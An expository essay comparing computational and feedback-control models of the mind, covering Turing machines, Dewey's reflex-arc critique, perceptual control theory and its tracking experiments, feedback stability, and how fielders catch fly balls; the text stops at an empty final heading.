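# Computation and Feedback Control as Models of the Mind, and What Each Implies for Building Intelligent Systems

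## Two descriptions of what a mind does

The input-computation-output model and the feedback-control model are two general accounts of what minds and brains do. In the input-computation-output model, the mind receives information, transforms it by rules, and then responds. In the feedback-control model, the brain acts to keep what it senses near preferred values, sensing and acting at the same time. Both models took their modern form in the 1940s and 1950s, according to the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired. The feedback-control model came out of cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and animals, while the input-computation-output model drew on a proposal that single neurons work as logical devices.

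The input-computation-output model has since dominated psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, but the feedback control model has persisted. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has argued for it since the 1990s, and *How does a control theorist explain cognition?* (The Transmitter, October 2026) features Maxim Raginsky, who applies control theory to both biological and artificial intelligence.

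### Turing's machine

The input-computation-output model takes its exact form from a paper on the foundations of mathematics, Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, he first had to define a mechanical procedure exactly, and he did so by describing an imaginary machine.

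The machine has a tape, which is a strip of squares as long as the job requires. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. At any moment the machine scans a single square and is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two numbers with only four working states. The tape holds a number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so that even zero has a mark. So 1 is written as 11, and 2 as 111. To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost square of 11011, where the 0 separates the two numbers.

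| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | keep the 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | keep the 0, move right, go to state 4 | keep the 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, halt |

In state 1 the machine erases the first mark. In state 2 it moves right until it reaches the gap and fills it, leaving 01111. In state 3 it moves back to the left end, and in state 4 it erases one more mark. After eight steps it halts with 00111 on the tape, and 111 is the code for 2. No rule in the table refers to numbers. The rules only specify when to write or erase a mark and which way to move, yet the result is correct arithmetic. This is largely why the idea appealed to people who wanted a physical account of reasoning.

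Turing's original machines were meant to print the digits of an infinite decimal forever, and he classed a machine that stopped producing digits as defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the halting condition to the logician Emil Post. This condition gives a computation a beginning and an end, with the input on the tape at the start and the output on the tape when the machine stops. Turing also mentioned "choice machines", which wait at certain points for an outside operator to decide how they should continue, but he set them aside. That restriction was sensible for a theory of calculation, but it means that nothing happening outside the machine affects the process between start and halt.

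### From the clerk to the mind

Turing defended his definition by describing a person at work. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing supposed that such a clerk can take in only a few symbols at a glance. The clerk's next step depends on those symbols and on his "state of mind", and Turing assumed that the number of relevant states of mind is finite. A machine with one state for each of them can do the clerk's work. For readers uneasy about states of mind, Turing replaced them with written notes that the clerk leaves himself after every step, saying how to continue.

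This argument is about people who are calculating by rule. Extending it to a theory of the mind requires a further premise, that recognising a face or deciding to leave a party is also calculation, though the person is unaware of it. *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) traces how others supplied that premise. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts matched the all-or-nothing firing of neurons to the 0s and 1s of logic. John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* followed in 1958. By 1967 Ulric Neisser, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, was comparing the study of human cognition to "trying to discover how a computer has been programmed". Kelty-Stephen and colleagues read Turing himself as always stopping short of concluding that the brain is simply a computer.

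The resulting view, the computational theory of mind, holds that thinking is the manipulation of representations according to rules. A representation is something inside the system that stands for something else, as the row of ones stands for a number. Wheeler (1993) argued against the theory in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, but called it the received opinion in mainstream cognitive science.

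The computational theory of mind came with a division of the mind into three stages. Perception builds a representation of the world from sensory signals, cognition reasons over that representation to reach a decision, and action turns the decision into commands to the muscles. Roboticists call this sequence sense-think-act. The philosopher Susan Hurley called it the "classical sandwich", with cognition as the filling.

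The layout gives researchers a way to study behaviour they can't yet explain, as Cisek, though a critic, explains well in his chapter of the 2022 collection. When nobody can say how some input leads to some behaviour, a researcher can guess at an intermediate representation, which splits one hard problem into two easier ones, and then look for that representation in the brain. Any rival model has to offer another way of dividing the problem.

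The theory has also loosened since Neisser's day. The earlier psychologists thought of programs with if-then rules and memory buffers, while many researchers now think of networks that learn to map input patterns to output patterns. Cisek treats both as versions of the same view, because in both the mind's job is to turn a given input into the right output.

### A circuit and not an arc

The objection to this picture predates the computer. By the 1890s psychologists had begun to organise their subject around the reflex arc, in which a stimulus excites a sensory nerve, a central process follows, and a movement results. John Dewey's *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896) discusses the standard example of a child and a candle. In the usual account, the light is a stimulus and reaching for it is the response, then the burn is a stimulus and pulling back is the response.

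Dewey objected that the child's encounter with the candle begins with looking, not with light. Looking involves movements of the head and eyes, which help determine what the child sees. As the child reaches, sight guides the hand, and the reaching keeps the eyes on the candle. The burn then changes the seeing itself, because from then on the child sees a light that means pain. Dewey called this "a circuit, not an arc".

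In Dewey's second example, which is closer to engineering, a person hears a frightening noise and runs. Dewey pointed out that the sound has to persist in the running, "to keep it up, to control it", and that the person runs to change the sound or get rid of it. This is very nearly a feedback loop, but Dewey's account lacks a quantity for the loop to regulate.

Engineers had the missing vocabulary by the 1940s. In a closed loop, the system senses the results of its action and corrects the action while it is still running. In an open loop, it does not make such corrections, just as a thrower cannot correct a dart's path after releasing it. A control system keeps a quantity, called the controlled variable, near a preferred value, called the reference value. *The Things We Do* illustrates this with a car's cruise control. If the driver sets it to 65 miles per hour, speed is the controlled variable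 and 65 is the reference value. A hill is a disturbance, which is anything other than the controller's own action that pushes the controlled variable away from its reference value.

The leading cyberneticists Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby applied such ideas to living things. William Powers, a control engineer who had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War, built a psychology on them called perceptual control theory. In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), Richard Marken wrote that conventional psychology treats behaviour as evoked motor output, while Powers treated it as perceptual input that the organism controls. The magazine *The Psychologist* gives the example of a sugary meal. In Powers's view, the meal disturbs a variable that the body was already regulating and goes on regulating afterwards, rather than acting as a stimulus to which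 the body responds by lowering its blood sugar.

Cisek came to the same view from the other camp. He is a professor of neuroscience at the University of Montréal with a background in computer science and artificial intelligence, and he later trained in recording from the brains of monkeys. Cisek (1999), in *Beyond the computer metaphor*, argued that the usual description of behaviour, as the computation of a response to a stimulus, is incomplete because it covers only what happens between the stimulus and the action. It leaves out the way the action changes what the animal senses next, and animals act, on his account, "in order to affect perceptions". (He went on to apply this to the old puzzle of how symbols get their meaning.)

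In the 2022 collection he put the contrast more briefly. An input-output device takes an input and produces the proper output, whereas a control system produces whatever output results in the proper input. Someone has to decide which outputs are proper, and for a machine-vision system the designer does. Proper input is easier to define for an animal. It is whatever input signals that the animal is fed, warm and safe.

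One consequence is that two kinds of behaviour that psychologists usually separate look alike. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, notes that we call behaviour stimulus-response when a predator appears and goal-directed when hunger grows. In both cases, something outside or inside the animal has pushed it out of a desirable state, and the animal acts to return to it.

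### An inheritance from dualism

Dewey described behavior as a circuit in 1896, but the sandwich model, which places cognition between perception and action, prevailed. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) offers a historical explanation. Plato and Descartes believed that the mind is not physical. A nonphysical mind needs one interface through which the physical world affects it and another through which it affects the world. Those interfaces are perception and action. Twentieth-century psychologists replaced the nonphysical mind with a physical process of computation but kept the interfaces. Dewey had criticized the reflex arc on much the same grounds, calling it a survival of a dualism that goes back to Plato.

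Cisek also gives a reason why so few people re-examined the arrangement. Psychologists compared the mind to software, which can run on any suitable hardware, so the details of the brain seemed irrelevant. They could therefore develop their categories (attention, working memory, decision-making) with little regard to neuroscience, and Cisek is not surprised that these categories later fitted the brain badly.

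This history is a weaker argument against the layout than it may look, because an idea with dubious origins can still be true. Eyes and muscles are different organs, and someone with no opinion about souls might well suppose that something sits between them. The early sources were not all dualists, either. Cisek's own list of early sources for the ideas of representation and computation includes Thomas Hobbes, a thoroughgoing materialist. The history does show that the layout can't be taken for granted as common sense. Whether brains are organised that way is a question for evidence, and Cisek's evidence from anatomy and brain recordings does not depend on whether he is right about Plato.

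### A car in a crosswind

Steering a car shows where the two models differ and where they are similar. Suppose a driver is on a straight road when a gust starts to push the car to the right.

In the simplest input-computation-output model, the driver's brain first works out where the car is and where it is heading. It estimates how hard the wind is pushing, predicts the drift, calculates the steering angle that will cancel it, and sends the command to the arms. The brain does all the difficult work before the hands move. The driver succeeds if the angle was right for the conditions.

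On the feedback-control model, the driver does not need to estimate the wind. The controlled variable is the car's position in the lane, and the reference value is somewhere near the middle. As the car slips to the right, the driver turns the wheel to the left, then eases off as the car comes back. There is no point at which calculation finishes and action begins. There is also no single correct wheel angle, since the wheel moves with every gust while the car's path hardly changes. The driver succeeds if the car stays in its lane. *A brief introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, from Living Control Systems, uses this example to define control. The driver controls the car's path because, when a crosswind tends to disturb it, the driver acts against the effect.

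A driver who corrects for a gust of wind may sense only the car's drift, not the wind itself. An observer who recorded only the wind and the steering wheel would see that the driver turned the wheel against each gust, and could easily conclude that the gust was the stimulus.

A defender of the input-computation-output model can fairly reply that the sequence could run many times a second, with each pass taking in the results of the last. This closes the loop, and digital cruise control works this way. The difference in timing between the two models can therefore become very small. The two sides still disagree about whether the driver has to work out a full account of the wind and the car on each pass or only the drift. They also disagree about whether to judge the system by its output or by the input that its output brings about. Catching a fly ball is a better test than steering because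 the two models lead to different predictions about how a person will run.

### Three separate questions

Disputes about these models tend to mix up the questions of how brains work, what "computation" means, and how to build intelligent machines, though answering one seldom settles another.

Cisek's main claim is an empirical one about how brains work. He concedes that a control system is a special case of an input-output system, one whose input depends on its output, but he objects that the general description is too loose to guide research. A car does process energy, he points out, but nobody could explain the windscreen wipers from that description alone. He expects little resistance to the claim that the brain is a control system, but he expects people to dispute his further claim that accepting it "changes everything" about how to divide the brain into parts.

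What counts as "computation" is a matter of definition, which brain recordings cannot settle. If computing is anything a Turing machine could carry out, then the chip in a cruise control computes, and a brain could be entirely a controller and still compute. If computing is only the manipulation of symbols to turn an input into an output, far fewer things do it. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the dispute over whether the brain is a computer comes down to this choice of definition. Kelty-Stephen and colleagues reply that if everyone may choose a different definition, the comparison's scientific use is unclear. Both points seem right, which is a reason to ask which definition any particular theory relies on.

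A mistaken theory of the brain can still lead engineers to a useful device. Cisek himself grants that networks that map inputs to outputs are impressive at what they do. Even if brains are controllers, not every intelligent machine has to be one. The comparison matters most for machines that, like animals, must keep something within limits despite constant outside disturbances.

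## How a negative feedback loop works

A negative feedback loop is a closed loop whose action reduces the difference between the sensed value and the reference value. A simple laboratory task has all the parts of one. A person uses a handle to move a cursor up and down a screen, trying to keep it level with a mark, while a computer also moves the cursor up and down. The person can see where the cursor is, but not how much the computer has moved it.

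Start with what the person sees, which is the cursor's height above the mark, p. The person wants some height r, which here is zero, so the error is r − p. The person moves the handle, which shifts the cursor by an amount o, the output. The larger the error, the larger the shift:

o = G(r − p)

G is the gain, the amount of corrective action per unit of error. The cursor's actual height is the handle's shift plus the computer's push, d, which is the disturbance:

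p = o + d

That height is what the person sees, so the loop is closed. All of this goes on at once, and both equations have to hold together. Putting the first into the second gives p = G(r − p) + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the computer pushes the cursor up by 10 millimetres and the gain is 50. With r = 0, p is 10/51, or about 0.2 millimetres, and o is about −9.8. The handle cancels nearly all of the push, even though the person's equation doesn't include d and the person responds only to the 0.2 millimetres that remain.

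That small remainder is necessary in this kind of loop. If the error were zero, the output would be zero too, and the cursor would jump back up. A higher gain leaves a smaller remainder: about 1.7 millimetres at a gain of 5, and 0.02 at a gain of 500. If the person now wants to hold the cursor 5 millimetres above the mark, the same equations give p of about 5.1 and o of about −4.9. The person changes the reference value and the handle position follows, without the person having to work it out beforehand.

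### What an observer sees

As with the gust and the steering wheel, an observer could take the computer's push for a stimulus and the handle's movement for a response, and treat the close relation between them as a fact about the person.

The relation between the disturbance and the person's output depends mostly on the handle. If tiredness halves the person's gain to 25, the output hardly changes, from −9.8 to −9.6. If the experimenter swaps in a handle that moves the cursor twice as far, the person moves it about half as much, though nothing about the person has changed. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) calls this a behavioural illusion.

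He gave the example of a bird, with eyes fixed in its head, that turns to follow a bug. When the bird follows the bug well, the bug's image hardly moves across the retina. This is a problem for a stimulus-response account, in which the image's movement triggers a turn of the right size, because there is very little stimulus to account for a large and precise turn. A high-gain loop can produce such a turn from tiny slips of the image.

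A thermostat shows the same pattern. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin (2013) notes that room temperature stays nearly flat while the heating output rises and falls with the weather, which the thermostat does not sense. Yin concludes that any search for a function from input to output is bound to fail. That seems too strong, because the output in the loop above is exactly 50 times the error. But the input varies so little that slight noise can hide this relation.

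### The tracking experiments

Powers ran the cursor task with practised subjects. The computer's push varied randomly but slowly, with each swing lasting about five seconds or longer, and each run lasted a minute. Subjects typically kept the cursor within about 2 per cent of full scale. The correlation between the push and the handle was normally above 0.99 in absolute value, although the subjects could not see the push. The correlation between the cursor and the handle was normally below 0.1.

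The second figure is odd, since o = G(r − p) makes output proportional to error and so implies a perfect correlation. The likely explanation is that people keep moving the handle for as long as they see an error, so its position reflects the error accumulated so far. Powers's data suggested this. The cursor's offset then depends on how fast the push is changing, which over a long run is uncorrelated with the size of the push. Powers took the near-zero figure to mean that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down". An analyst who compared the cursor with the handle's speed might well have found the missing relation, but a standard analysis of stimulus and response would have discarded the cursor's offset, the only thing the subject could see.

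In another run, Powers made the handle move the cursor a third as much near the centre as near the edges. Most subjects didn't notice, but the graph of handle position against push curved just as the new handle required. Powers had deliberately produced the behavioural illusion by changing the handle's effect.

He then showed subjects four cursors, each with its own random push, and one handle that moved them all. Each subject picked one cursor to hold steady. Powers could tell which it was because it moved far less than expected from the pushes and handle movements combined. Control failed when he covered that cursor with cardboard, but not when he covered the others. Powers called this kind of experiment the test for the controlled variable. *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control* (Mansell and Huddy, 2018) describes the steps: the experimenter guesses which variable the person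 controls, disturbs it, and checks whether the person resists. If the person doesn't, the experimenter guesses again.

Other researchers fitted feedback models to individual people and compared each model's movements with the person's. Mansell and Huddy list 21 such experiments, with correlations of 0.94 or higher. Those correlations are remarkably high for psychology, but they are less informative than they look. Parker (2018) notes in *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach* that a person who tracks well stays close to the target, so any model that tracks well will resemble that person. Only three studies compared the feedback model with an open-loop one, and two of those specified the open-loop model poorly. Mansell and Huddy write that researchers typically tested the models on new disturbances, but Parker found that most studies reported the fit on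 the same trials used to tune the model.

*A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (Parker et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies with 53 participants in all. It concluded that people do counteract disturbances and track their own reference values, which differ from person to person. It also found that researchers had tested the model in a limited range of conditions, and that no study had modelled the theory's account of learning.

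### Where loops break

A feedback loop reduces error only if its corrections oppose the error. In an experiment that Parker describes, Richard Marken and Powers reversed the handle's effect on the cursor partway through a run. For about half a second, people's corrections drove the cursor away from the target. Then they reversed their movements and regained control.

A loop with the right sign can still fail by correcting too much. Let x(t) be the error at step t, and let the controller correct by a multiple k of the error it sees:

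x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

The error shrinks toward zero if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k must be between 0 and 2. When k = 1, the error reaches zero in one step. When k is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots by less each time, and when k is above 2, it overshoots by more each time.

Now suppose that the controller's information is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

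To find the limit, we look for solutions in which the error is multiplied by a constant λ at every step, which requires λ² − λ + k = 0. If k is between 0 and 1/4, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the error fades without swinging. If k is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair whose product is k, so each has size √k. The error then swings back and forth, and the swings change by a factor of √k per step, so they die away only if k is below 1. One step of delay has halved the safe range. The table shows an initial error of 10 over five steps.

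| k | Current information | Information one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5 |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6, −0.3 | 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 |

The delayed controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed, much as people do when a shower's hot water is slow to arrive. With two steps of delay, the limit falls to about 0.62.

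A loop with a gain of 50 can still be stable if its output builds up gradually. If the person recalculated the whole output at each step, a push of 10 would produce an output of −500, and the next would be 24,500. In his simulations, Powers avoided this by letting the output move only a fraction K of the way towards its newly calculated value. The distance from the settled state then changes by a factor of 1 − K(1 + G) per step, so K(1 + G) takes the place of k and has to stay below 2. With a gain of 50, K must be below 2/51, or about 4 per cent. So a good controller needs more than a sense-think-act sequence that runs many times a second, because each pass must also change the output by only a little.

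Delay limits how quickly people can correct errors. Parker reports that the delay round the loop is about 180 milliseconds when people track an unpredictable target, and that their movements lag such targets by 180 to 450 milliseconds. For a correction that runs continuously, the rate of correction multiplied by the delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57, so a delay of 0.18 seconds limits the rate to about 8.7 per second. Powers's slow pushes left plenty of time for correction, but a push that reversed several times a second would be over before the correction arrived. People also follow regularly repeating targets with little or no lag, which a simple delayed loop cannot do. Adding prediction to the loop is one possible solution.

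### Loops above and below

A single loop holds one quantity near one value. To explain ordinary behaviour, Powers stacked loops in layers, with the output of a higher loop setting the reference values of the loops beneath it. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) uses the example of tennis. A player has no muscle command for winning, so the goal of winning sets lower goals, such as keeping the ball in court and away from the opponent, and these set still lower ones.

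The lowest-level loops run through the spinal cord. Sensors in the muscles and tendons signal length and force, and motor neurons combine these signals with reference signals from higher levels, as Powers describes in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993). The difference between the sensor and reference signals drives the muscle.

This arrangement offers an answer to an old puzzle about movement. The reflexes that hold an arm in position resist anything that pushes it away, so they ought to resist voluntary movement as well. In Powers's scheme, a higher loop changes the reflexes' reference values, and the same reflexes pull the arm to its new position and hold it there, so the brain doesn't have to switch them off.

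There is some evidence for layers. In a 1986 experiment by Marken, people used two paddles to keep three cursors evenly spaced, although they could not move the third. They held the spacing steady while the cursors wandered. Parker reports that a model with two upper loops, each setting references for the two lower ones, matched people's movements with a correlation of 0.98. In a later study, Marken and colleagues found that people took longer to control more complex perceptions, even when the action was the same key press. Powers's theory implies this, but so does any theory in which complex judgements take more processing.

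*The Neuron as a Direct Data-Driven Controller* (Moore, Genkin, Chklovskii and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a single neuron is a feedback controller that steers its surroundings, including other neurons and the outside world, towards a desired state. McCulloch and Pitts had treated the neuron as a logical device, and most recent theories of what neurons optimise have focused on prediction. These predictive theories work well for neurons in the early stages of sensory processing, but less well for neurons whose activity correlates with behaviour.

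In engineering, a "direct data-driven" method designs a controller straight from records of a system's inputs and outputs, instead of first building a mathematical model of the system, as is usual. According to the talk abstract *What does a neuron do?*, the model neuron implicitly identifies how its loop behaves and accounts for several known observations, including a switch from strengthening a connection to weakening it. Fitting known observations is a reasonable start for a theory, but it is weaker evidence than finding a neuron that keeps its input near a reference value when an experimenter disturbs that input. Even that finding would not settle how the whole brain works, because a system can work differently from its parts. Engineers build cruise controls out of transistors that are only switches, and they could presumably build a calculator out of controllers.

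### Controlling the body or controlling what one perceives

Many neuroscientists who study movement agree with Powers that the brain uses feedback but disagree with him about what it controls. Engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which in this field is usually the body. On the plant-control view, the brain estimates the current state of the limbs from the senses and its own past commands, then computes commands that will bring them to a desired state. On the perceptual-control view, a person reaching for a cup acts to close the visible gap between hand and cup, and the arm moves in whatever way closes it. Researchers who hold the first view therefore look for the commands that would produce a movement, while those who hold the second look for the percept that the movement controls.

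Yin argues that computing commands is too demanding for the brain, which would have to know the masses of the arm's segments and the properties of the muscles, and work through a good deal of physics in real time. He cites the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who observed that a trained runner's steps look identical only because the senses keep correcting them. If the muscles received the same commands at every step, the steps would be different and ugly.

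This argument is strong against commands fixed in advance, but weaker against current plant-control theories, most of which combine feedback with prediction. Yin also claims that a thermostat with a powerful computer could not control a room's temperature by predicting disturbances, yet some real heating systems adjust for the outdoor temperature, usually alongside feedback from indoors. The two views can also converge if a plant-control theorist counts the handle and the cursor as part of the plant, because the desired state of the plant is then the cursor on its mark. They differ most when several percepts could guide the same movement, because the choice of percept then changes how the person moves.

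### Objections to Powers's theory

In 1960 the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists called the servo model, which treats a person as a feedback device, a "greatly oversimplified inadequate description" of some restricted parts of behaviour. Powers replied that engineers had invented these devices to take over jobs that people were already doing, so the machine imitated the person. That is a fair point about history, but it does not answer the charge of oversimplification. The hierarchy of loops is a better answer, though there is much less evidence for it than for the single loop.

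In 2003, the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected to the theory's attempt to explain purpose by mechanism and defended the established view that self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability, improves performance. Jeffrey Vancouver, who works on control theories of motivation, had argued that confident people may pay less attention to their errors and so correct them less. Mansell and Carey report that people performed worse in an analytical game when Vancouver's group raised their confidence, and that later work replicated this. The result counts against a simple rule that confidence helps. But one could expect confidence to cause complacency without believing in control loops, and nobody in this dispute had measured a loop's gain.

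The small samples are also a concern, since in several tracking studies the only participant was the author. Mansell and Huddy answer that the theory is about individuals, and that group averages can mislead. They cite a simulation by Powers in which every individual tried harder when rewards fell, yet across the group, those with more reward made more effort. This is a good reason to study people one at a time, but researchers still need to study many of them, preferably people unfamiliar with the theory.

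The plainest weakness lies in the task. The experimenter asks people to hold something steady, and they do.

 

Powers applied his equations to animals that had no instructions. A rat in a cage gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If the rat controls its rate of food, it should press twice as fast when n doubles, and it should stop pressing when free pellets arrive at the rate it prefers. Powers wrote that both predictions match what experimenters see. But they concern average rates over many presses, so they reveal little about how an animal corrects a movement while making it. Studying those corrections requires a task in which people move freely without being told which quantity to control.

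## How a fielder catches a fly ball

When a batter hits a ball high into the air, an outfielder perhaps 90 metres away has about four seconds to reach the spot where it comes down. Researchers call the question of how fielders do this the outfielder problem. Nobody tells the fielder which quantity to watch, and a camera can record the whole run.

### Predicting the landing point

In the input-computation-output model, the fielder watches the start of the ball's flight, works out where it will land and runs there. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* traces this solution to Saxberg, who suggested that outfielders perceive the ball's initial speed, direction and angle and use them to simulate its flight internally. Such a simulation is an internal model, which is a part of a system that predicts how the world or the system's own body will change.

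Without air resistance, the prediction takes two lines of algebra. Let u be the ball's upward speed at launch, v its horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The ball's height after t seconds is ut − gt²/2. It returns to its starting height at time T, having travelled a distance R:

T = 2u/g

R = vT = 2uv/g

A ball that leaves the bat at 20 metres per second upwards and 20 metres per second forwards stays up for 4.08 seconds and lands about 82 metres away.

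The hard part is estimating u and v. The fielder sees a small dot and can't convert its movement into metres per second without knowing how far away it is. The range depends on the square of the launch speed, so a fielder who overestimates that speed by 5 per cent will run to a spot more than 8 metres too deep. Because of air resistance, a well-hit baseball flies only about half as far as it would in a vacuum, so the internal model also has to include drag, and ideally wind and spin.

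### Chapman's rule

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder can arrive at the landing point without knowing where it is. His argument concerns the elevation angle α, the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

Suppose that the fielder is already standing at the landing point. Because u = gT/2, the ball's height can be rewritten as (g/2)t(T − t). Its horizontal distance from the fielder is whatever it still has to travel, v(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives

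tan α = (g/2)t(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent grows in proportion to time, by about 0.245 every second in the example. For a fielder standing anywhere else, the factor doesn't cancel and the tangent grows unevenly. The table gives the tangent for three fielders who stand still, with the middle column calculated for the exact landing point, 81.5 metres.

| Time after launch | Fielder at 75 m | Fielder at 82 m | Fielder at 90 m |
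|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 seconds | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 3 seconds | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

For a fielder standing at 75 metres, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises by 0.27 in the first second, 0.31 in the second and 0.47 in the third, and the ball will go over the fielder's head. At 90 metres, the rises shrink from 0.22 to 0.19 to 0.12, and the ball will drop in front. So a fielder should run back if the ball seems to climb faster and faster, and run in if its climb slows down.

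A fielder can see the tangent of the ball's elevation angle without knowing the ball's distance or true speed, because the tangent matches the height of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of the face. The rate at which the tangent rises is the ball's optical speed, and a change in that rate is optical acceleration.

The same arithmetic applies to a running fielder. Suppose the fielder at 90 metres jogs in at a constant 2.1 metres per second, which brings him to the landing point just as the ball arrives. The gap between them closes at 22.1 metres per second instead of 20, and this closing speed replaces v in the formula. The tangent again rises at a constant rate, 0.222 per second. A fielder can therefore run in whatever way keeps the optical acceleration at zero, a strategy called optical acceleration cancellation. It is a feedback loop with optical acceleration as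 the controlled variable and zero as the reference value, and the landing point does not appear in it.

If the fielder keeps the tangent rising at a steady rate c, he must end up at the ball. After time t, the ball's height divided by the gap equals ct, so the gap equals the height divided by ct. When the height reaches zero, so does the gap. This argument doesn't depend on gravity or the parabola, so it also works for a ball slowed by air resistance, provided that the fielder can run fast enough to keep up. The parabola only ensures that the right running speed is constant.

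*The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2006) argues that an even looser rule would work. The fielder only has to keep the elevation angle rising without letting it reach 90 degrees. The angle would fall back to zero if the ball were going to land in front of him, and pass 90 degrees if it were going over his head. Keeping the tangent rising at a steady rate is one way to avoid both.

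### Balls hit to one side

Chapman analyzed balls coming straight at the fielder. For balls hit to the side, he suggested that the fielder also stay in horizontal alignment with the ball, but he offered no evidence that people do this.

In 1995 Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a single rule for both directions, called the linear optical trajectory. The fielder runs so that the ball's image moves in a straight line, with its upward and sideways angles growing in proportion. One objection is that the rule doesn't help when the ball comes straight at the fielder. The ball then has no sideways angle, so its image moves along a straight vertical line whether or not he is going to catch it.

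In McLeod and colleagues' theory, separate loops control how fast the fielder's gaze tilts upwards and how fast it turns sideways to follow the ball. The sideways turning may be zero or steady, but it must not accelerate. At each moment, the first loop requires the fielder to be on a circle around the point beneath the ball, and the second requires him to be on a line. He runs to where they cross. His direction and speed follow from keeping the two rates under control, so he never chooses either.

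Two experiments tested this on real catches. In the first, five club-standard cricketers caught tennis balls from a machine, with plenty of time to reach them. Three drew level with the ball and then matched its sideways speed, while the other two got ahead of it and slowed down. In the second, which had six fielders, the balls fell from above in less than two seconds, and the fielders who had furthest to run let their gaze keep turning at a roughly steady rate. A strict linear optical trajectory doesn't allow for this variety, because it ties the sideways angle to the upward one on every catch.

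McLeod and colleagues then simulated fielders running for the 165 balls that people had caught in the harder task. Simulated fielders following the researchers' rule were on average 19.0 centimetres from the real ones, hardly more than the 15.9-centimetre error in measuring the real positions from the video. Those following the linear optical trajectory were 22.4 centimetres off. But each simulated fielder copied the real one for the first 0.6 seconds and took its target rates from what that person had seen. The comparison then usually lasted only about 0.7 seconds, until the person's hands went up.

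None of the simulated fielders predicted where the ball would land. McLeod and colleagues rejected prediction because real fielders were still moving when they made the catch, whereas a fielder who knew where the ball would land would presumably go there and wait. That assumption is plausible for a casual game of catch, but it is a weak argument against prediction in general, because fielders who predict the landing point only have to get there on time, and arriving early commits them to a forecast that may be wrong.

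### Changing the ball in mid-flight

In an early test, *The Optics and Actions of Catching Fly Balls* (Michaels and Oudejans, 1992) found that catchers cancelled optical acceleration until just before the catch, even with one eye covered. But when people watched a moving dot on a screen and judged whether the ball would land in front of them or behind, only some of them used acceleration. Michaels and Oudejans claimed "broad, though not unequivocal, support" for Chapman. Filming ordinary catches could not show which strategy a fielder uses, because trajectory prediction, the linear optical trajectory and optical acceleration cancellation all lead to successful catches along similar paths. As in the tracking tasks, an experimenter has to disturb something to find out what the person is controlling.

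In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009), Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren studied twelve university players, eight men from baseball and four women from softball. According to Brown University, where the work was done, each player wore a headset and ran freely after virtual balls in a space of about 12 by 12 metres. On some trials the researchers changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so that it followed a path no real ball could take.

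The theories predict different responses to an impossible path. A fielder who relied on an internal model of normal flight would compute a landing point from the first part of the path, and that point would be wrong once the path changed. A fielder who was cancelling optical acceleration would see the ball's image speed up or slow down and would adjust. The players' movements fit optical acceleration cancellation but neither of the other two theories. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported the team's conclusion that what players see steers their running from moment to moment, so they don't need to model the flight internally.

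Chapman's mechanism also has support from researchers associated with a rival theory, the linear optical trajectory. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) describes Chapman's mechanism as the only one that studies have supported for balls hit directly towards the fielder, and cites dogs catching Frisbees and working mobile robots as further evidence. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) accept that fielders cancel optical acceleration even under pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic. McBeath was one of the originators of the rival theory.

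When a fielder speeds up, he also changes the speed of the ball's image, and he reacts to everything he sees with a delay. Either effect could make him overshoot. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, simulated a fielder following Chapman's rule, and included both the delay and his own acceleration. The simulated fielder still caught a broad range of balls, and his paths largely matched those of real runners. However, Kistemaker and colleagues could not reconcile some details of the real paths with the rule, so people either do something slightly different or do something in addition.

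### What Cisek takes from it

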